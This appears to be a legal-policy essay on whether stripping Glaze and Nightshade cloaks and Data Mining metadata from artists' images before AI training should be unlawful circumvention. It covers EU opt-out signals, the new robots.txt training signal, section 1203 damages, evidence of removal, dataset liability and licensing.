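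Artists may get some evidence from another duty in the Act, which requires model providers to publish a summary of their training content. The summary must include the names of their crawlers, the collection period, and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An illustrator could learn that a company scraped a big art-hosting site, but her own portfolio site would almost certainly be too small to appear. The European Commission recommends that companies answer rightholders' questions about particular domains, but they don't have to.

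### Agreeing on a list of signals

The code refers to "other" protocols without naming them, so the reference means little until they are identified. The Commission held a consultation on which protocols these should be, which closed on 23 January 2026 after an extension, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. The Commission planned to hold workshops, publish a list of generally agreed protocols and review it at least every two years, according to IE-Forum's *De Commissie start een consultatie over protocollen voor het voorbehouden van rechten*.

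CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, reports in *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement. In October 2026, Creative Commons still listed "no agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs, along with developers' failure to respect existing tools such as robots.txt.

Part of the problem is that an opt-out signal works automatically only if everyone means the same thing by it, and competing systems divide up AI uses differently. Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, launched a system in September 2025 with separate settings for training, for supplying material to an AI system's answers, and for search. Really Simple Licensing, which US online publishers support, adds categories for all AI use and all automated processing. By December 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains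 the robots.txt standard, had defined only two terms in its draft and was not close to agreement on either, according to Wolters Kluwer. An illustrator who opts out of "AI" in one system and "training" in another may have reserved rights over different uses.

People also disagree about where to put the signal. IPTC, which created the Data Mining field with the PLUS Coalition, has offered to help with the Commission's process. A field inside the file travels with it, but developers have reason to dislike this approach. A crawler can read one robots.txt file and skip a whole site, but it has to download a picture before it can read the field inside. If it finds an opt-out there, it has already made a copy. On a strict reading of the law, that copy is unlawful because the artist had reserved her rights, and LAION's case was about a copy made only to check something. A court would probably not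 punish a developer for downloading a file to find out whether it could use it, but no court has ruled that way.

Technology companies have objected to mandatory opt-out mechanisms. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a project run by the industry group CCIA, Wham (2026) argues that mandating ineffective opt-outs would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive, and that the Commission should support international standards instead. There is still some agreement on standardisation. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) also concludes that opt-outs need clear criteria for validity and standardised, machine-readable reservations.

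The companies have since moved on their own. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a shared training signal in robots.txt, based on a draft that Anthropic's Kevin Kelley had submitted to the IETF that day. A site owner would refuse training like this:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

With the new signal, the illustrator no longer has to know the name of every company's crawler, and she can refuse training without disappearing from search results. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to implement the signal "in the coming months" and to keep respecting its existing crawler controls. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reports that none of the three companies honoured the signal as of 1 November. An existing asterisk rule won't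 count as the new signal, so site owners have to add the new lines. The companies also interpret the signal differently. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google it will also stop Gemini from using the site to ground its answers.

Once these companies act on the signal, they will find it very hard to argue in a European court that it isn't machine-actionable. But an older robots.txt rule or a tag in a file can still be a valid reservation, even if the companies chose to support a different signal. The new signal also doesn't help the many artists whose hosting services don't let them edit robots.txt.

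The rules could also change. The European Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive, including the effect of the mining exceptions, and says it will explore whether EU copyright law needs adjusting for AI.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan gives developers more freedom than the EU does. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone, including a company, use a work for data analysis if the purpose isn't to enjoy the work's expression, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Japan has no formal opt-out, but guidance from its Agency for Cultural Affairs suggests that getting past a technical block such as robots.txt may count as unreasonable harm where the owner is likely to sell the material as a dataset. Fine-tuning a model to reproduce one artist's expression may also fall outside the exception. The UK is stricter than the EU. Its mining exception covers only non-commercial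 research, so a company that copies pictures there for training generally needs a licence whether or not the artist has opted out. The government proposed an EU-style exception with opt-outs in December 2024 but has since shelved the plan, according to Out-Law News, partly because respondents thought that individual creators could never opt out across every platform and every copy of their work.

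## Should stripping count as circumvention, and what would follow for training data?

There is a good case for a law against knowingly removing an anti-training protection in order to train on the work. Section 1201 is a poor way to achieve this because it mostly ignores why someone defeated a measure, and its damages could reach absurd totals when software processes pictures in bulk. Lawmakers could instead require developers to obey opt-outs, and then it would matter much less whether a cloak counts as a technological measure under Section 1201.

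### The case for liability

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for banning the removal of cloaks, but the Nightshade team, copyright owners and companies suing scrapers have made most of the points such an argument would need.

*Nightshade* describes a "power asymmetry" between AI companies and the people whose work they use. It points out that obeying an opt-out is optional, that small AI companies have no incentive to do so, and that nobody can reliably detect a company that ignores one. Publishers still depend on companies honouring the training opt-out signal that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed in October, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. A law with penalties would also bind companies that never promised to honour opt-outs.

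Cost is another reason. In the United States, an illustrator who sues for infringement can usually claim fixed damages and legal fees only if she registered the picture in time. Otherwise she has to prove how much money the copying cost her, which may be very little for one picture. Section 1203, which sets the remedies for circumvention, has no such condition. It guarantees a minimum sum and lets the judge make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, so she could have to pay the company's if she loses.

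Deliberate removal also shows that the developer knew about the refusal. Someone who runs a cloak remover has noticed cloaks in the data, or at least expects to find some, and has decided to defeat them. Reddit makes a similar argument in its *Complaint* (2025), which alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased fortyfold after Reddit told the company to stop. Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI would also struggle to say they had never heard of Nightshade, because its makers told them about it before publishing.

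Many copyright owners say they shouldn't have to opt out at all. In *A Thousand Times No*, a conference panel on opt-outs (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), Thomas Sullivan, a lawyer for copyright owners, said the U.S. Copyright Office had agreed with them in its 2025 report on training. He said the office found opt-outs inconsistent with the principle that using someone's work requires consent. The office wasn't discussing circumvention, but if use requires consent by default, a developer who removes a cloak is overriding a refusal that the artist shouldn't have needed to express.

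### The case against

Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* objects to giving private technical measures the force of law, because the freedom to use facts and to make fair use of works would then depend on a website owner's permission, even for public material. The group also thinks such a law would reward websites like Google's that can build sophisticated barriers, rather than the small institutions that scrapers knock offline, which can't. Its examples are the University of North Carolina's library catalogue, which scrapers overwhelmed in December 2024, and the biodiversity database Discover Life, which bots slowed to a halt two months later. Authors Alliance would deal with such cases through tort and contract claims that require proof of actual harm.

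Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that companies' efforts to charge AI developers for access to the open web also shut out everyone else. Large developers can afford to pay. Reddit says that Google and OpenAI have both signed agreements for its data. A university laboratory or a new company can't easily do the same, so a broad rule could leave AI training to firms that are already rich.

Exemptions from section 1201 are a slow remedy. Weinberg, in *Unbalanced Interests*, counted 96 organisations and individuals who took part in the 2024 exemption round and filed over 1,000 pages. Many wanted permission for things he considers already lawful, such as showing film clips in class, making e-books accessible to blind readers and testing software for security flaws. If cloaks counted as access controls, an archive that saves smaller copies of pictures might also have to apply for an exemption, and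 so might a service that cleans up pictures before describing them to blind users.

Weinberg also found only 12 lawsuits in the preceding three years with a meaningful connection to the ban on circumventing access controls. Five came from one maker of design software. All 12 included ordinary copyright claims, so he suggests the ban may be redundant.

### How well the objections fit a cloak

An artist's lawyer could reply that most of these objections are about barriers on websites. A cloak doesn't hide facts or shut anyone out. The artist usually owns the copyright in her picture, whereas Authors Alliance complains that Google and Reddit want to control other people's material. She can also run Glaze for free, so protecting cloaks wouldn't favour rich websites the way protecting Google's SearchGuard might.

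Critics can answer that rich companies would use cloaks too. The Nightshade paper suggests that Disney might apply the tool to its pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with other owners on the concept "Mermaid", and it reports talks with several companies that want to use the tool.

The objection about fair use is harder for the artist to answer. If training on her picture is fair use, legal protection for the cloak would let her forbid a lawful use simply by running a free program on the picture. Courts that require a link between circumvention and infringement would avoid this result, but not all courts require one.

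Weinberg's point about redundancy is weaker here. His count covers a period before most of the AI scraping cases. A circumvention claim also stops being redundant once a court decides the copying was fair use, because it may then be the only claim the artist has left. The remedies Authors Alliance prefers wouldn't help her much either, because a bot that downloads 400 pictures won't crash her website, and lost commissions aren't damage to a server.

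Much of this disagreement is about whether training should require permission, so it is hard to settle without answering that question. People who think it should will see removing a cloak as taking something without paying, while those who think training is fair use will see the cloak as an attempt to take back a freedom that copyright law gives them.

### What 100,000 pictures could cost

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 cloaked pictures, 200 from each of 500 artists. Every file has a Data Mining field that prohibits AI training. The developer runs one program over the whole collection to remove the cloaks and delete the fields. Suppose also that a court treats the cloaks as access controls and the fields as copyright management information (CMI), and finds that the developer had the knowledge section 1202 requires.

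govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* gives the sums in section 1203: $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention", and $2,500 to $25,000 for each CMI violation. The total depends on what the court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Removing the cloaks | Deleting the fields |
|---|---|---|
| Each picture (100,000) | $20 million to $250 million | $250 million to $2.5 billion |
| Each artist (500) | $100,000 to $1.25 million | $1.25 million to $12.5 million |
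| Each run of the program (1) | $200 to $2,500 | $2,500 to $25,000 |

The same afternoon's work could therefore cost the developer as little as $200 or as much as $250 million for the cloaks alone. Whether an individual artist can afford to sue also depends on how the acts are counted. If each picture counts separately, an artist with 200 pictures could recover $40,000 to $500,000 for the cloaks, which might be enough for a lawyer to take the case. If the whole run counts as one act against her, she could recover at most $2,500.

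Courts have counted violations in surprising ways. In *Stockwire Research Group, Inc. v. Lebed*, Judge Seitz (2008) ruled against defendants who had taken a promotional documentary about a company's shares from a password-protected website, stripped its protections and copyright notices, and posted it online three times. She counted three CMI violations and awarded the maximum for each, $75,000 in total. But she counted 11,786 acts of circumvention, one for every time someone watched the film through the defendants' YouTube account. At the minimum of $200 each, that came to $2,357,200.

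The judge in Stockwire counted the two claims differently because only the circumvention provision has the phrase "per act of circumvention". Her circumvention count is still odd, because the viewers didn't circumvent anything. For the CMI claim she followed McClatchey v. Associated Press, where another court counted one violation although the photograph went to 1,147 subscribers. The defendants had defaulted, so they weren't contesting the claims.

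In a more recent case with a far larger award, DISH Network sued the operators of a website that decrypted its Sling TV streams and showed them for free. Vondran (2025), in *DISH Network L.L.C. v. DOES (2023)*, reports that the court counted 2,469,250 violations and awarded $493,850,000, again at the minimum rate and after a default. Counting streams makes more sense in that case, because the site used a key to decrypt the programme each time someone watched.

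None of these cases involved one command that altered thousands of different works. Counting each picture separately seems most natural, since each is a separate work with its own cloak. The developer would cite McClatchey, which reasoned that Congress didn't intend a windfall unrelated to what the defendant did. Seitz took that view of the CMI claim and refused to award at least $29 million for three uploads.

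Her method of counting circumvention would alarm anyone who shares a dataset. If the developer gave the cleaned pictures to 50 companies and each copy of a picture counted as a separate act, the total would be 5 million acts and at least $1 billion in damages.

Judges can triple the damages if someone commits another violation within three years of losing a case. They can also reduce the damages for an innocent violation, even to nothing, and they must waive them entirely for a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution that proves it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law. A university laboratory that shrank the pictures without knowing about Glaze would therefore pay nothing, but a judge could still order a startup that did the same to pay damages.

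If a cloak is only a copy control, which is the more plausible theory, the developer owes nothing under section 1201 for using the program. A supplier's damages depend on the number of devices, products, offers or services. A company that sold a remover to 40 customers might owe $8,000 to $100,000, regardless of how many pictures those customers cleaned.

An order to stop selling the program could matter more than that. A judge can also order the destruction or modification of a "device or product involved in the violation", which would cover the program and perhaps the cleaned dataset. Artists might ask for the order to cover the trained model too, but it's a stretch to say that a model was involved in cleaning that happened before it existed.

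### Would routine resizing need a safe harbour?

Developers would need protection for accidental removal mainly if US courts treated cloaks as access controls, because the ban on circumventing those doesn't require intent. Congress could exempt processing that a developer applies to every picture for reasons unrelated to anti-training protections. Shrinking every picture to 256 pixels because the model takes that size would qualify.

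Some developers would try to abuse the exemption by choosing an ordinary step because it also removes cloaks. A court could ask whether the developer would have used the step if cloaks didn't exist.

Developers have less excuse for losing notices than for accidentally damaging cloaks. Shrinking a picture inevitably rewrites its pixels, but software can copy the Data Mining field into the new file. An exemption could therefore cover accidental damage to a cloak, provided the developer preserves any notices it finds.

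### What a developer would have to record

A developer that wanted to defend itself later would need a record for each file. For the illustrator's picture, it might contain:

- the web address, the time of the download, and a digital fingerprint of the file as it arrived;
- the exact text of any opt-out signals in robots.txt, the web page, the HTTP header and the file's metadata;
- the developer's decision about whether it could train on the picture;
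- the result of any test for cloaks, and which detector it used;
- each change the software made, with its settings and the reason for it;
- a fingerprint of the version that went into training.

The exact text matters because software may not recognise every signal, and someone may need to check its decision later. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes a way to make that decision. Software would classify each use as allowed, disallowed or unknown, and the most restrictive statement would normally apply. If robots.txt permitted training but the picture's metadata prohibited it, the software would classify training as disallowed. If it found no signal, it would classify training as unknown, which doesn't mean permitted.

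Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. At one kilobyte each, the records for a dataset the size of LAION-5B would take up about 6 terabytes, compared with about 117 terabytes for the pictures even if they averaged only 20 kilobytes each.

A bigger problem is that good records help the people who might sue. Testing for cloaks creates evidence that a company knew about them, so a law that punished only knowing removal would give companies a reason not to test, because they could then plead ignorance. Lawmakers could require companies to check for opt-out signals, which take little effort to read. Requiring them to check for cloaks would be harder to justify while the best published detector is available only to researchers.

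### How could an artist prove removal?

If a court gave the artist's expert access to the training data, the expert could try a comparison:

1. Take the cloaked picture exactly as she posted it, and find the developer's copy.
2. Run a cloak detector on both. Suppose it finds a cloak in her file but not in the developer's.
3. Put her file through the resizing and compression that the developer admits using, and run the detector again.
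4. If the detector still finds the cloak, something other than those steps probably removed it from the developer's copy.

Detectors make mistakes, so the expert would need to repeat this with many pictures. It also works only if ordinary processing leaves enough of the cloak to detect. The artist should keep the file she posted, because Glaze selects its target style partly at random and might not produce the same cloak again. The artists in Andersen doubted that an expert could detect removal from training data alone, but their original uploads would at least give the expert something to compare with that data.

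An artist without access to the training data has much less evidence. A model's good imitation of her style doesn't show that anyone removed a cloak, because the model may have learned from unprotected copies elsewhere, or the cloak may not have worked on it.

Reddit says it caught Perplexity by using "the digital equivalent of marked bills" to trace data from Google's search results. An artist could put a unique hidden mark in a picture and post it on only one page. If the mark turned up in a dataset or a model's output, she would have evidence that the picture was copied, but not that a protection was stripped from it. Methods for working out which training pictures most influenced an output can't show stripping either. *Generative AI and intellectual property* (Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on reducing copyright problems, covers these methods and reports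 a clear lack of transparency about what companies train on.

### Who answers for a dataset that someone else cleaned?

Suppose one company removes the cloaks and notices from 100,000 pictures and sells the result to another, which trains a model. Only the seller has defeated the protections. The buyer received ordinary files and may not know they were ever cloaked. It would probably not be liable under section 1201 unless it ordered or directed the removal, as Perplexity allegedly directed SerpApi's searches. The seller could also be liable under section 1202 for distributing pictures that it knew had lost their CMI.

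The buyer still makes its own copies, so the artists can sue it for infringement, and it will plead fair use. In the EU, an artist can argue that her opt-out still applies even if the buyer never saw it.

This leaves a gap, because a large company could buy cleaned data from a small supplier that can't pay damages. Lawmakers could close it by making buyers liable if they knew, or should have known, that the supplier had removed protections. A sales page advertising "de-Glazed" art would be a clear warning, but missing metadata wouldn't, because ordinary tools often delete it.

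Under such a rule, buyers would probably ask for the supplier's file records and a promise to cover any claims. The records would be more useful, because the promise is worth only what the supplier can pay, while the records would let the buyer check a sample of pictures against their original web pages before training.

### Leaving treated pictures out

A developer can avoid these risks by detecting treated pictures and discarding them. This doesn't remove or weaken the protection, so it seems unlikely to count as circumvention. *Nightshade* presents this outcome as a success and describes it as a "do-not-train" filter.

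A law against removing protections would make filtering more attractive to companies, because skipping the protected pictures that a program like LightShed detects would be safer than cleaning them.

Filtering loses more usable data if the detector makes mistakes. At the 10% false-alarm rate of the best filters tested in the Nightshade paper, a developer would discard about 585 million clean pictures from a dataset the size of LAION-5B. The paper adds that these filters tend to reject unusual pictures, which are important for teaching a model to handle rare cases. A detector as accurate as LightShed would discard far fewer clean pictures.

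If enough illustrators added protections to their work, a model trained on data with those images filtered out might become noticeably worse at contemporary illustration. Companies would then have a reason to buy clean files from the artists. Filtering doesn't stop someone who wants to copy one particular artist, though, because that person chose her 20 pictures for being hers and won't discard them.

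### A direct duty to obey opt-outs

Lawmakers could require developers to obey opt-outs, as the EU largely does, instead of relying on circumvention law. Courts then wouldn't have to decide what a cloak controls or whether anyone removed it.

Such a duty works only if developers can recognise the signals. The IETF started its AI Preferences group nearly two years ago to develop common ones, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). The group has adopted two drafts, one defining the uses that people can allow or refuse and the other explaining how to attach those choices to a website or file. It missed the August 2026 target that IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* listed for both. In November Cooper reported that the definitions of training and search were nearly settled, but that members were still arguing over other uses, such as an AI system using a web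 page to answer a question.

The August version of the vocabulary defines training as using material "to modify the learned parameters of an AI model" that generates content. That seems to include a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on one artist's pictures. However, permission for search includes permission to train models that a company uses only for search, so an artist who allows search but refuses training may still have her work used to train a search model.

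Keller and Thomson say their draft doesn't require anyone to follow a preference. They write that "Preferences are not a security mechanism", which a defendant could quote to argue that a signal is not an access control. But they also intend the vocabulary for countries where a stated preference has legal effect, so a legislature could adopt the definitions and add its own penalties.

The signal that the four companies announced in October is a separate proposal. Kelley submitted it to the IETF as an individual draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Individual drafts have no formal standing there, and anyone can submit one; the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year. Cooper still thinks the proposal could become the standard in practice, because all four companies have committed to supporting it by 2027. It uses the group's definition of training but has no matching signal for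 search.

Relying on companies to choose the signals has drawbacks. Microsoft currently lets websites refuse AI uses with the NoArchive and NoCache tags. Rijo reports that these will stop working as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027 unless the site switches to the new signal. An artist who added a tag years ago and doesn't hear about the change will lose her opt-out. OpenAI promises to apply the new signal to "foundational generative AI training", a phrase that may not cover all later fine-tuning. A law could define which training the signal covers and require companies to keep honouring older signals for some years.

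Even a perfect signal can get lost when a picture moves to another website, as the panel with Rendle and colleagues heard. Copyright owners raised the same problem with the U.S. Copyright Office. A legal duty would therefore work better alongside a fingerprint registry like the one proposed in the study for the European Commission.

### A narrower ban on removal

A duty to obey opt-outs wouldn't protect an artist who used Glaze but never added an opt-out signal. To protect her, lawmakers could ban people from knowingly removing a protection without permission in order to train on the work. The ban wouldn't cover archives, accessibility services, accidental resizing or most security research, although researchers who test a removal tool by training on the results might need an explicit exemption. Unlike the rules on copy controls, this ban would apply to the person who removes the protection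 as well as to the supplier of the removal tool.

Congress would still have to decide whether fair use is a defence. If it is, the ban adds little in cases where courts consider training fair use. If it isn't, the artist gets the veto that Authors Alliance fears. Congress could compromise by allowing the defence for research and criticism but not for commercial models that compete with the artist, though lawyers would then dispute what counts as competition.

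Senator Maria Cantwell and colleagues introduced the COPIED Act in Congress in 2024 and again in 2025. It would restrict the removal of provenance information (machine-readable details of a work's origin and history) and require consent to train AI on works that carry it. Glaze's cloak contains no such information, so the bill probably wouldn't cover it unless the program also added a label.

Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would instead let copyright owners demand a developer's training records to find out whether it used their work. If the developer refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them.

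### Payment and disclosure

Licensing would make removing protections unnecessary, because an artist who agreed to training could supply the clean file. It works best for owners of large collections, such as Reddit or a picture agency. Individual illustrators might get very little from a general scheme. If AI companies paid $100 million a year into a fund, split equally among the pictures in a dataset the size of LAION-5B, each picture would bring in about 1.7 cents. An illustrator with 400 pictures would receive less than $7 a year.

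A fund could pay more for pictures that have more influence on a model's outputs. Arnaudo and colleagues list such royalties among the proposals in their review. This would require a reliable way to measure each picture's influence. It would also raise the question of whether an artist should earn money when a model imitates her style, which copyright doesn't protect.

Disclosure is less burdensome and would help under any of these rules. The summaries that EU law requires cover the main sources of training data but not what a company did to individual files. Regulators could also ask each company whether it looks for known cloaks and, if it finds one, whether it skips the picture, cleans it or trains on it unchanged. Companies could answer without revealing their datasets. Artists would learn whether Glaze was likely to make any difference, and a false answer would be evidence against the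 company that gave it.
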